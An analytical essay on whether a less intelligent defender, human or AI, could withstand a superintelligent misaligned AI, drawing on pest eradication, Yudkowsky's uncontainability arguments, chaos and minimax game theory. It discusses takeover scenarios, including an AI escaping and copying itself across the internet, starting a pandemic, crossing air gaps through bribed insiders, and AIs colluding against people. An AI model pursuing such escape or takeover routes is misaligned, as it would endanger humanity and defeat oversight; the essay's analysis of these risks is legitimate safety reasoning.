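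Human effort varied even more than the terrain. The Emu War involved three soldiers for about five weeks. The screwworm campaign lasted decades and cost more than $750 million, but Vargas-Terán (2005) put the benefit to American producers alone at $796 million a year, enough to pay for the campaign in about a year. The Australian government had no comparable reason to keep shooting emus, and gave up much as the great powers gave up their small wars.

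The animals' intelligence seems to have made little difference. Rats are far cleverer than flies, yet people have removed rats from hundreds of islands and are now struggling with flies in Texas. This suggests that when the gap in intelligence is very wide, being somewhat smarter may help the weaker side less than having more room or breeding faster. But the evidence is weak, because the animals differed in so many other ways.

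Emus, rats and screwworms were also among the animals best at surviving humans, so judging human power by them understates it. Species that are easy to wipe out don't need eradication campaigns. The dodo, for example, disappeared within about a century of the Dutch landing on Mauritius in 1598, though nobody had set out to eradicate it.

### Brains or culture?

One objection to the ape analogy is that humans owe their power to culture rather than to their individual brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this argument in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), using "culture" to mean the tools, techniques and customs that people learn from each other and improve over generations. One of his examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people lived there and ate some of the same plants, but the explorers didn't know how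 to prepare them properly.

Henrich also describes tests in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and causes, but were much better at learning by watching others.

The history of the screwworm supports his argument. Ranchers in 1850 had the same kind of brain as Knipling and Bushland, but they had no radiation, planes or theory of insect populations, so they couldn't stop the fly from eating their cattle. The imaginary war against the chimpanzees also depends on culture. It isn't at all obvious that a thousand humans with no tools or education would beat a thousand chimpanzees in a forest.

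If Henrich is right, the analogy is evidence about the power of accumulated knowledge, and a brilliant AI working alone might achieve less than people expect. But chimpanzees have lived near humans for a very long time without acquiring our culture, so the ability to accumulate knowledge must depend partly on the brain. An AI could also run thousands of copies of itself that share every discovery immediately, and within months it could have knowledge that its opponents had never seen.

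A defender AI would at least start with similar knowledge to the attacker's, because both would have learned from roughly the same human books and papers. The attacker would have to build any lead in knowledge, and the defender might notice it doing so.

### An opponent that can read

Animals can't read, build radios or agree on a plan for next year, but a defender AI could do all of these things. It would share a language with its opponent, know the same science and have access to many of the same weapons. It would also understand a plan like the release of sterile males if someone told it about the plan, which a fly could not.

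Apes lack whole abilities that a less intelligent defender has, which is a good reason not to infer that the defender would lose just because apes would. The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that humans can already understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory. If he is right, a gap like the one between humans and apes may never occur again, and a superintelligence would differ from us only in speed and capacity.

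Even if Deutsch is right, the defender has to understand the plan before it succeeds. The success on Curaçao came seventeen years after Knipling and Bushland's discussion, but the flies on the island were gone less than six months after the releases began. A defender that needs ten years to work out the attacker's plan is not much better off than one that never could, unless it can slow the attacker down.

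We also don't know whether Deutsch is right. A gorilla presumably doesn't know what kinds of thinking it lacks, and we might be equally unaware of a kind that we lack.

### Surviving and being in control

Rats live in almost every city despite centuries of traps and poison. This might give someone hope that a less intelligent side can always survive somewhere.

Animals can survive without controlling what happens to them, though. Gorillas have survived, but whether they keep their forests depends on what people decide about logging, mining and national parks. Fences keep emus where farmers want them. Russell's point is about who decides, so it would hold even if there were ten times as many gorillas.

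Most surviving species have also never faced a serious attempt to exterminate them, so their survival isn't evidence that they could resist one. Humans seldom want to exterminate anything. An optimist could argue that a superintelligence might not want to exterminate us either.

People can wipe out a species without meaning to. Spatz and colleagues report that islands have about 5 percent of the world's land but 61 percent of its known extinctions since the 1500s, and that invasive species are the main cause of native wildlife loss there. The sailors who brought rats to islands weren't trying to harm the birds. An AI that covered the world's farmland with power stations could likewise kill most people without intending to.

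### What two AIs would share with people and pests

An AI can copy itself onto any suitable computer it can get into, much faster than a rat can breed. If a misaligned AI escaped and spread across the internet, removing it would be like clearing rats from a continent. The defenders would have to find every copy, and then keep watching for one that somebody had stored on a disconnected drive. The animals that beat us had numbers and room but didn't understand what we were doing. An escaped AI could have both advantages and also understand the defenders' methods, so it might recognize their traps.

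Defenders would also be prone to relax, as ranchers and officials did once the screwworm was gone. An AI that monitors computers doesn't get bored, but the people who decide how much computing power it gets may give it less after several quiet years.

The defender AI could copy itself too, and might survive without outthinking anyone. But its job is to protect people, who take decades to raise a new generation and can't be restored from a backup. The defence would have failed if 99 percent of humanity died, even though a rat population recovers from a loss that large.

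## The argument that a smarter side has strategies the other cannot foresee

*Strong uncontainability*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of someone in the tenth century trying to predict how people a thousand years later would cool their houses. He would understand the problem and could offer sensible ideas, such as building somewhere cooler or running a stream through the living room, but he wouldn't think of an air conditioner. Even if he saw exact drawings of one, he wouldn't expect it to work. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which makes it hot, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which makes it cold enough to cool the house. To understand the design, he would need to know how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

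The tenth-century observer is a more troubling case than the screwworm fly that couldn't understand a factory for sterile flies, because he could read and reason as well as we can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote many of Arbital's entries on AI, uses the observer to argue that a superintelligence could defeat us with a plan we wouldn't recognise as dangerous even if we saw it.

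### Unpredictable moves and unrecognisable plans

Most people who lose at chess lose to a plan they would have understood if they had thought of it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* is about this more ordinary kind of defeat. It holds that when perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor once rejected a story about a superhuman mind because nobody could write it. If you could always predict where Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, would move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself.

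The principle is about what a weaker side can predict in time. A reader objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone who checked one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* adds that we can often predict the result of a game better than the moves. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's turns you write down a probability for each legal move, and another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue, because a move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it and probably better than you realized if Deep Blue does.

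This is how Yudkowsky can be confident that a superintelligence would win without being able to say how. But in chess the confidence comes from Deep Blue's record and from both players starting with the same pieces. With only a king left, Deep Blue couldn't win, however well it played. To predict who will win, we need to know what resources each side has as well as how intelligent it is.

The air conditioner example supports a stronger claim, that a smarter side may have strategies we would expect to fail even if we saw them. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or say with confidence what it can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a beginner on the board, though the beginner knows it won't knock the board over. An agent is *strongly* uncontainable if it also knows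 facts that we don't and can use them in plans that we would expect to fail. Stealing an ordinary clever enemy's plans is extremely useful, but a strongly uncontainable agent's plans might help us as little as an air conditioner's drawings would help someone who didn't know the physics behind it.

### Rich domains

The scope for such plans depends on the setting. Yudkowsky calls a domain rich if its strategy space is too large and irregular for us to find all the best plans, and if we can't use the rules we know to put firm limits on what someone could achieve in it. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because anyone who has learned the basic strategy can force a draw against a perfect player.

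A real game of chess is different because it takes place in a room with people. A player can distract the opponent, drug him, bribe the referee or move a piece while nobody is looking. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all practical problems are rich, or might be for all we know, because most things in the world affect many other things.

Even a circuit board can allow solutions its designers don't foresee. In 2002 the researchers Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which a program imitated evolution, trying out circuits and varying the ones that came closest to producing a steady oscillation. One successful circuit was a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers and had no oscillator of its own. The researchers hadn't foreseen this, and the program that found it had little or no intelligence.

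A side can surprise its opponent without being smarter. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that an AI searching an unfamiliar part of the strategy space could be unpredictable even if it were less competent than a human overall. A less intelligent defender might also surprise its attacker, although the smarter side should be better at telling which surprising plans will work.

### From surprise to defeat

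Applied to a defender AI with plenty of resources, the argument goes like this:

1. Having more resources protects a side against the kinds of attack it knows about.
2. A more intelligent attacker can search a larger part of the strategy space than the defender can.
3. In a rich domain, some of the plans that the defender hasn't considered will get round its defences.
4. So extra resources don't make up for the gap in intelligence, because the defender spends them on guarding against the wrong things.

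Human wars contain small examples of unforeseen strategies. In 1940 the Belgian fort of Eben-Emael had thick concrete, heavy guns and a garrison of several hundred. On 10 May fewer than 90 German soldiers landed on its roof in gliders and wrecked many of the guns with a new type of explosive charge. The fort surrendered the next day. Cheap obstacles on the roof might have stopped the gliders, but the Belgians hadn't expected anyone to land there.

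Once the gliders had landed, though, the Belgians could see what was happening, and the same was true of nearly every surprise in the wars that Arreguin-Toft counted. French and American generals understood guerrilla warfare even when they couldn't defeat it. The French army didn't expect Germany's main attack in 1940 to come through the Ardennes forest, yet one of its generals had rehearsed such an attack in a map exercise two years earlier. If a superintelligence could use plans that its opponent wouldn't recognise, it would have an advantage that neither side had in those wars, and we couldn't learn anything about how to survive it from the weak actors' successes.

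But step 4 follows only if the attack gets round the defences and the defender can't recover from it. Japan achieved almost complete surprise at Pearl Harbor in 1941 and still lost the war, because the United States could build ships far faster than Japan could sink them. Resources do make up for a failure of foresight if the first attack isn't fatal. The argument is much more worrying when a defender can lose nearly everything at once, as people might in an AI-designed pandemic.

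### The version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the argument again in their 2025 book of that title. Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that they compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. One of their reasons is that a superintelligence could find strategies nobody can now anticipate, in areas of science we don't yet understand. They also expect it to think thousands of times faster than people and to copy itself within minutes.

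Three chapters of the book follow an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself from its developer, gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually invents microscopic factories that reproduce themselves. Kraus replies that each obstacle Sable gets past shows people where to build a better one. For instance, the developer could guard its software more carefully and the laboratories tighten their security.

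Yudkowsky and Soares can answer this easily, because by their own argument the real plan wouldn't be the one in their book. Vitalik Buterin had argued that biological attacks, hacking and persuasion were each far from certain to succeed. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* gives him the same kind of answer, that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any we can come up with.

That is quite likely true, but a plan can be better than any on our list and still not be good enough. If every plan we can think of has a 1 percent chance of success, a much better one might have a 10 percent chance. The reply also applies equally to every possible defence, including a perfect one, so it can't be evidence that a particular defence would fail. Some of that evidence has to come from how rich the domain is and how far ahead the attacker is.

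### The observer's missing thousand years

The tenth-century observer could probably have learned the principle of the air conditioner in an afternoon from someone with a bicycle pump, which gets warm as it compresses air. Like the ranchers who couldn't stop the screwworm in 1850, he lacked science and industry, not intelligence. The cavalry regiment of 1825 has the same disadvantage against a modern army, which has two more centuries of industrial growth behind it. Like the conquests of Mexico and Peru, the air conditioner and cavalry examples show what a lead in knowledge can do, but not how quickly greater intelligence would produce one.

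*Strong uncontainability* acknowledges that everyone involved was *Homo sapiens*, but argues that this strengthens its case. If differences in knowledge alone can make people of equal intelligence incomprehensible to one another, a smarter mind should be able to become at least as incomprehensible to us. It also asks why we should be the first generation to have discovered the true laws of the universe.

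We know much more than people did in the tenth century about which things are impossible. The entry's example is that no amount of intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. It is a good example partly because it specifies chemicals. Physicists at CERN have turned tiny amounts of lead into gold by smashing nuclei together in a particle collider. A nineteenth-century chemist would have been right to say that chemistry couldn't do it, but wrong to say that nothing could.

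Modern scientists have also foreseen some inventions long before anyone could build them. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives two cases. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there, and Arthur C. Clarke proposed communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years early. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the physicist Richard Feynman, who worked out in 1959 that all the world's books could fit into a speck of dust. He knew this was feasible because DNA already stored information even more densely. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website for their book, concedes that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess the inventions of the next century but wouldn't have been totally helpless.

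Epoch AI admits that it picked successful predictions. Still, a defender that knows the relevant physics can prepare for a class of weapons without knowing the design of any particular one. Epoch AI also answers the objection that humans predicting a superintelligence are like beginners predicting a grandmaster. If we could show that a billion AIs as good as top human experts would be able to build a certain weapon in three years, a billion smarter AIs could surely build it at least as fast. This is a sensible way to estimate the minimum a superintelligence could do, but it can't rule anything out, since the smarter AIs might succeed where the expert-level ones failed.

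### Experiments, factories and time

Kraus doubts that an AI could develop new weapons as quickly as the book suggests, especially if it were only moderately superhuman, because that would require experiments and factories. Someone who invented the air conditioner in the tenth century would still have had to build one without precision metalworking or a power supply.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page on the book's website, compares research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop stays the same, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

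If a share w of a project's time is waiting that faster thinking can't shorten, then faster thinking can speed up the project by at most a factor of 1/w. For a project that would take human researchers ten years, even an infinitely fast mind would need five years if half of that time is waiting, one year if a tenth is, and about five weeks if a hundredth is. Much of the disagreement about sudden AI breakthroughs is therefore about how large w is.

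According to the page, a clever enough mind can make w small by getting more out of existing data, running many rough tests at once, building faster laboratory equipment, or designing something that works whichever of its guesses is right. Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule because researchers kept improving their methods, and they mapped most of the genome in the last two years.

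These examples are less one-sided than they look. Thirteen years is a long time for a project with thousands of people and billions of dollars. Einstein spent about the last thirty years of his life looking for a theory that would unify gravity with electromagnetism, and he did not find one by thought alone. On the other hand, mathematics needs no laboratory, and AI has advanced extremely quickly in it. An attack that needs only thought and a computer, such as a new way of breaking into software, would have a much smaller w than one that needs a new kind of factory.

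Nobody has good estimates of w for the technologies that matter most. Epoch AI says almost no one has worked out how long AIs of a given ability would take to build a specific dangerous technology, and it found only one public analysis of roughly this kind. That analysis concluded that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double its solar panels in weeks. If that's right, manufacturing may slow an established AI less than people assume, but an AI hiding from the authorities would start without a robot economy.

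Delay helps a defender only if it notices what is going on, which doesn't always require understanding the plan. A medieval lord who had never heard of air conditioning could still have seen a stranger building a large machine behind the barn and forbidden it. A modern defender could restrict access to laboratories and large computers to people with an approved purpose. This would block many plans the defender had never thought of, but it would also slow useful research, and an attacker could disguise its project as something ordinary.

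*Vingean uncertainty* gives another reason why an unforeseeable plan may leave visible signs. If we found an alien machine efficiently collecting energy, we could guess that somebody designed it for a purpose, even if we didn't know what the purpose was. Most ambitious plans need energy, computers, money or people's cooperation, so defenders can watch those without knowing what the attacker wants them for.

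### What chaos rules out

Some things are impossible to predict however clever you are. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially until prediction fails. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that this limits what any mind can plan. For instance, weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, and a superintelligence couldn't extend them indefinitely.

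Pinball is the clearest case. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round bumpers. If you start with an uncertainty of ε, then after n bounces it is

ε × 5ⁿ

An error the size of an atom in a pinball's position grows as large as the bumper after 12 bounces. Someone who knew the position to the nearest millimetre could predict about two bounces, and measuring it ten million times more precisely would add only ten more. Better instruments and more computing power therefore help very little in predicting a chaotic system.

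This rules out stories about superintelligence like the one in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), in which an AI in a sealed computer says something that slightly changes your tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends with deadly nanofactories. No mind could foresee such a chain, because it would pass through something chaotic long before the end. The page also suggests that people may be hard to manipulate precisely, since parts of the brain seem to be chaotic on timescales of less than a second.

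An attacker can avoid the problem by choosing plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a competent AI planner would look for such plans. Good pinball players catch the ball and send it up ramps where they know what it will do. Knipling and Bushland couldn't predict where any particular screwworm would fly, but they didn't need to. A swindler can't predict how any one person will respond to an email, but he can send it to a million people and expect some to fall for it.

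*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* goes further and argues that if chaos prevented an AI from making effective plans, it would also prevent humans from making them, yet humans do. People can also control some chaotic systems that they can't predict. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings wildly if left alone, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage over us, one would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which nobody has done.

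A more modest version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where everyone has to rely on rules of thumb, than for short-term ones. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts points out that leaders may make up for somewhat lower intelligence with charisma. It thinks chaos probably narrows the gap between humans and a superintelligence by more than people expect, but doubts that humans with specialised AI tools could close it.

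### Defences that leave little to outthink

Political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania) that war leaves less room for genius than people imagine. He is writing about states that use AI against each other, so his attacker has a government and armed forces, which a misaligned AI may not have.

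In his account, modern armies survive by spreading out, hiding and giving up ground slowly. A brilliant attacker could break through such a defence with the fewest possible losses, but it would still lose equipment, and its factories would limit how long it could continue. Good generals also take gambles that could fail. If the French had reacted faster in 1940, they might have cut off the German columns coming out of the Ardennes. An AI might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail.

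He thinks AI would be most dangerous in computer attacks. Even there, he says, it would have no reliable way across an air gap, which means keeping a computer physically disconnected from any network. The usual counterexample is Stuxnet, a program that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that wasn't connected to the internet. It probably got in on a USB stick. One success by the intelligence services of powerful states doesn't make the method reliable, but it does show that an air gap can be crossed. An air gap rules out a very large number of plans, but not those that exploit the people who install updates and carry data in and out, since they can make mistakes or take bribes.

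Weisiger also says that armies learn to vary their behaviour unpredictably, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time. This works when the defender knows the options. A guard who randomly picks which of three gates to watch will sometimes catch even a very clever burglar, but he won't catch one who has dug a tunnel. This kind of protection is clearest in formal games, where the rules list every possible move.

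Weisiger's best evidence is Ukraine, where each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets. Neither side had to foresee drone warfare in detail, because each had time to see what was hurting it and respond. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect a single campaign that is over before people understand it. Weisiger's reasoning therefore applies much better to an AI that has to fight for years than to one that can win in a week.

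### A defender only slightly behind

In the air conditioner example, the two sides are a thousand years apart, but a defender AI might be only a few months behind its attacker. The defender would then know almost all the same science and would probably think of most of the same plans. Kraus notes that by the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of other highly capable AIs in its way.

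Yudkowsky and Soares answer mainly that those AIs wouldn't be on our side. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* says that current methods don't produce AIs that do what their operators intend, and Kraus reports their worry that the AIs would collude and leave humans out. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* objects that the AIs supplying Buterin's defences could belong to the attacker's coalition and fail to deliver them. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* makes reliable alignment its first condition for a defensive AI. These are serious concerns about whether the defender is loyal, but they don't show that a loyal defender slightly less intelligent than its attacker would fail to see the attack coming.

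A simple model shows what would decide that. Rank all possible attacks by how good a planner has to be to find them. Suppose the defender finds and blocks everything up to level D, while the attacker finds everything up to a higher level, A. The dangerous plans are those between D and A that would get past the defender's general precautions. If such plans turn up at random, at an average of r per level, the chance that there is at least one is

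1 − e^(−r(A − D))

The levels are arbitrary units, and the figures are only an illustration:

| Average number of dangerous plans per level (r) | Attacker 1 level ahead | Attacker 5 levels ahead | Attacker 20 levels ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 39% | 86% |
| 1 | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |

In tic-tac-toe r is zero, and being smarter doesn't help. The air conditioner example is a good reason to believe that r is above zero in the real world, and that some plan will succeed if the gap is large enough. But it doesn't show whether a defender six months behind is in the second row or the last.

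The defender's resources can change both D and r, so their absence from the formula doesn't establish step 4. A rich defender can run more copies of its AI and pay for more experiments, which should raise D somewhat. It can also buy air filters, air gaps, spare power stations and software with proved security properties, which lower r by blocking whole categories of attack. So step 4 is true of a defender that spends its money only on guarding against attacks it has already thought of.

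Yudkowsky's statements about probability are fairly cautious. He says we should give any superintelligence with a realistic range of options at least a one in three chance of being cognitively uncontainable. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether anyone could, under the best conditions, be closer to 20 percent or 80 percent confident of having contained an AI in a sealed computer with hardly any way to communicate.

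## Games in which a weaker reasoner cannot be exploited

As in tic-tac-toe, being smarter doesn't help in matching pennies. Two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal their pennies at the same time. One player, the matcher, wins a point if the pennies match and loses a point if they don't.

Suppose the matcher is far more intelligent than her opponent. If he chooses heads or tails himself, she will probably find a pattern, because people are bad at behaving randomly. But if he flips his coin and plays whatever comes up, there is no pattern to find. Whichever side she shows, she matches him half the time, and her average score per round is

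½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0

As long as she can't see or influence the coin, her intelligence is worth nothing.

### The minimax theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player game of pure conflict with a finite number of moves has a safe strategy of this sort. In a game of pure conflict, whatever one player wins the other loses. Let p be the probabilities with which the first player chooses among his moves, q the probabilities his opponent uses, and u(p, q) the first player's average result. Then

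max over p of [min over q of u(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of u(p, q)] = v

Suppose one player in a finite two-player zero-sum game commits to the probabilities with which he will choose each move, and his opponent learns them and picks the reply that hurts him most. Von Neumann showed that if both play as well as they can, the first player's average result is the same as if the opponent had to commit first. This average, v, is the minimax value of the game, and in matching pennies it is zero. A player who has found the right probabilities can publish them and still average at least v against anyone, provided he keeps each random choice secret until he has played it.

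The value of the game may still be bad for the weaker reasoner, though. The guard who randomly picks one of three gates to watch catches a burglar only one time in three. A second guard would raise the chance to two in three, and a third would cover the last gate. In the formula from the opening section, a is nonzero because more resources make the defender safer, and b is zero because the burglar's intelligence makes no difference.

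Winning half the rounds on average also does little to protect a side that can't survive one defeat. A player who chooses each move by coin flip will win ten rounds in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

### A poker strategy that almost nobody could beat

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 319 trillion situations where a player must decide what to do. In 1997 two researchers wrote that nobody was likely to ever solve full-scale poker. In January 2015 a group at the University of Alberta announced that it had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em.

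*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a program, Cepheus, that learned the game by playing against itself. It tracked how much better it would have done with each move it hadn't chosen, then shifted towards the moves that would have done better. After 1,579 passes through the whole game, which took 4,800 processor cores 68.5 days, its strategy was very close to perfect.

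A perfect opponent who knew the poker program Cepheus's strategy exactly would win an average of only 0.986 big blinds per 1,000 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Someone who played perfectly against Cepheus for 12 hours a day for 70 years would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind.

In each situation, Cepheus looks up a set of probabilities in a table and uses them to pick a move at random, without modeling its opponent. A person who knew nothing about poker strategy could do the same with the table and a source of random numbers. A less intelligent defender could likewise work out its strategy slowly and in advance, or copy one from someone else. With more computers and more time, it might reach a strategy that a cleverer attacker couldn't improve on.

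The safe strategy also does well against players who make mistakes. Visitors to the project's website played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus. Even the best fifth of the regular players lost 0.087 big blinds per hand, more than a professional hopes to win from a weak opponent.

Earlier poker programs show that an ordinary record of wins and losses can hide how exploitable a program is. The group's 2009 program lost to Cepheus by 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand, slightly less than its 2008 program did. But an opponent designed to exploit the 2009 program could have won 441 thousandths per hand, compared with 267 against the 2008 program. Go programs that beat the best humans turned out to have a similar weakness.

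### When one machine is much simpler than the other

Cepheus was safe from exploitation because its makers could compute nearly perfect play. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991; journal version 1993), Ben-Porath asks how much more complex a player's strategies must be than an opponent's for the player to profit from the opponent's limitations.

An automaton is a simple model of a computer with a fixed number of states, each of which specifies a move. The current state and the opponent's last move determine the next state. For example, an automaton with two states can play heads until the opponent first plays tails, then play tails forever. The current state is the machine's only record of the game so far. A machine with more states can distinguish more histories and respond differently to each, so the number of states measures one kind of reasoning power.

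In Ben-Porath's model, two players repeat a game of pure conflict for ever, and each wants the best average result per round. One chooses an automaton with n states and the other an automaton with Q(n) states, where Q(n) is at least n. Both may choose their automata at random. Let V be the minimax value of a single round and V(n, Q(n)) the value of the repeated game. His main theorem is:

If ln(Q(n))/n → 0 as n → ∞, then V(n, Q(n)) → V.

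The condition holds when Q(n) is any polynomial. If the larger machine has n¹⁰ states, for instance, ln(Q(n))/n is 10·ln(n)/n, which shrinks to zero. So for large n, being bigger by any fixed power gives the larger machine almost no advantage. To keep an advantage as n grows, it has to be exponentially bigger.

Ben-Porath also proved that a large enough machine does win. If it has more than about exp(c·n·ln n) states, where c is a constant, it can hold the smaller player to the payoff that player could guarantee by committing to a single move. In matching pennies, the smaller player then loses every round from some point on.

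To defend itself, the smaller player can flip a coin n times before the game, build the results into its automaton and repeat that sequence forever. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives a short proof that this works. Suppose, for example, that the sequence has 1,000 moves and the opponent has a million states. The opponent's state at the start of a cycle fixes how it will respond during the next 1,000 rounds, so it has at most a million ways to play them. Each is a method of guessing 1,000 coin flips, with at most about two chances in a billion of getting 600 or more right. The chance that any of the million methods does that well is at most about 0.2 percent.

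The defence fails when the opponent has enough states to distinguish all the possible sequences. It can then learn the sequence during the first cycle and predict every move after that. Later work found that this takes far fewer states than Ben-Porath's proof had used. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, call the two players "smart" and "much smarter", and show that the threshold for almost complete prediction in matching pennies is near 2ⁿ states. These are results about very large n, so the figures here are only illustrations:

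| States of the smaller machine | States needed to predict it (roughly 2ⁿ) | Memory needed for that many states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 bits |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ | 50 bits |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ | 1,000 bits |

The last column makes the theorem much less reassuring. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states a computer can be in, so an exponential lead in states may be a small lead in memory. An opponent with a million states has about 20 bits of memory. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, and any phone could record the whole sequence and play it back. The theorem doesn't show that an attacker would have to be exponentially more intelligent in any ordinary sense.

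Ben-Porath's model also leaves out part of what intelligence does. It distinguishes carrying out a strategy from choosing one, and assumes that each player can consider every strategy its machine could run. The smaller player therefore has less memory but no less ability to choose a strategy, whereas a less intelligent defender AI might have less of both.

### Running out of coins

A matching pennies player who flips a new coin every round gives his opponent no pattern to learn, so no amount of memory will help the opponent. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) shows that if a player has only (1 − γ)n random coin flips for a game of n rounds, his opponent can win at least γ points per round on average. With 80 flips for 100 rounds, the opponent can win at least 20 points in total.

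The opponent does this by listing every sequence the player could produce from his 80 flips. After each round she crosses off the sequences that don't fit what he has played, and she bets on the move that comes next in most of those left. But the list starts with 2⁸⁰ sequences, about a million billion billion, so the method requires an enormous amount of computing.

Cryptographers stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random to any opponent with realistic computing power. This depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Budinich and Fortnow prove that when both players have realistic computing power, a small supply of coin flips is enough for nearly safe play if and only if one-way functions exist. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, show that without one-way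 functions, a small supply isn't enough in any two-player game of pure conflict. They call the existence of one-way functions the major open problem of cryptography.

A defender could avoid playing predictably by buying a device that turns physical noise into random bits, but it would have to realise that it needs one. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), weaker language models tended to play predictably whatever the prompt, while stronger ones could randomise when prompted to. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that rewording a version of matching pennies made models much less likely to consider the game-theoretic solution.

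Better prompts can help a language model play less predictably. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) tested a model against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs for 100 rounds each. Only the programs could see earlier moves, but a suitable prompt made the model's play random enough to defend it against them. These results are for 2025 models, and any model with access to an ordinary random number generator can do better still.

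### Payoffs, bargains and hard sums

A fair coin is the right defence in matching pennies only because the payoffs are symmetrical. Suppose the matcher wins three points instead of one when both pennies show heads. If her opponent keeps flipping a fair coin, she can always play heads and win an average of one point per round. He should play heads only a third of the time, which would limit her average to a third of a point. A defender who misjudges how much the attacker gains from each target would likewise randomise with the wrong odds.

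In larger games the right probabilities may be too hard to find. Chess also has a minimax value, and a player who knew the perfect strategy would be guaranteed at least that value, even against Magnus Carlsen. But the game has too many positions for anyone to compute that strategy, so the better player usually wins.

The players' interests must also be completely opposed. If two people have to agree on how to split $10 and get nothing if they fail, neither can guarantee himself anything, and a clever negotiator may take nearly all of it. Hubáček and colleagues show that when every player in a repeated game can do better than his guaranteed minimum, the players need hardly any randomness to reach an equilibrium, because threats of punishment deter them from deviating. A misaligned AI that could trade with people or threaten them would be in a contest of this kind, where being better at bluffing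 and persuasion could matter a great deal.

### A move that only one side knows

Now suppose that the matcher has discovered she can balance her penny on its edge, and that under the real rules this beats both heads and tails. Her opponent doesn't know the move exists. These are his results:

| | She plays heads | She plays tails | She plays edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| He plays heads | −1 | +1 | −1 |
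| He plays tails | +1 | −1 | −1 |

If he plays heads with probability p, his average is 1 − 2p when she plays heads and 2p − 1 when she plays tails. With p = ½ both are zero, which is why he thinks he is safe. But his average when she plays edge is

p × (−1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = −1

for every value of p. His guaranteed result has fallen from breaking even to losing every round, and no change in his probabilities will help. Von Neumann's theorem still holds for the game they are really playing, whose value to him is −1. He correctly solved a different game.

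A hidden move hurts him only if it does well against the whole mixture he is playing. If edge beat heads but lost to tails, for example, it would average zero against a fair coin, just like her other moves. This gives some reason to prefer varied defences to a single strong one, even when nobody can say what they are meant to stop.

The weaker player may also learn. Suppose he could copy the new move after seeing it, and a round was a draw when both players used it. If he took five rounds to learn it in a 100-round game, he would lose about five points instead of 100. But if losing the first round ended the game, he would have no chance to use what he had learned.

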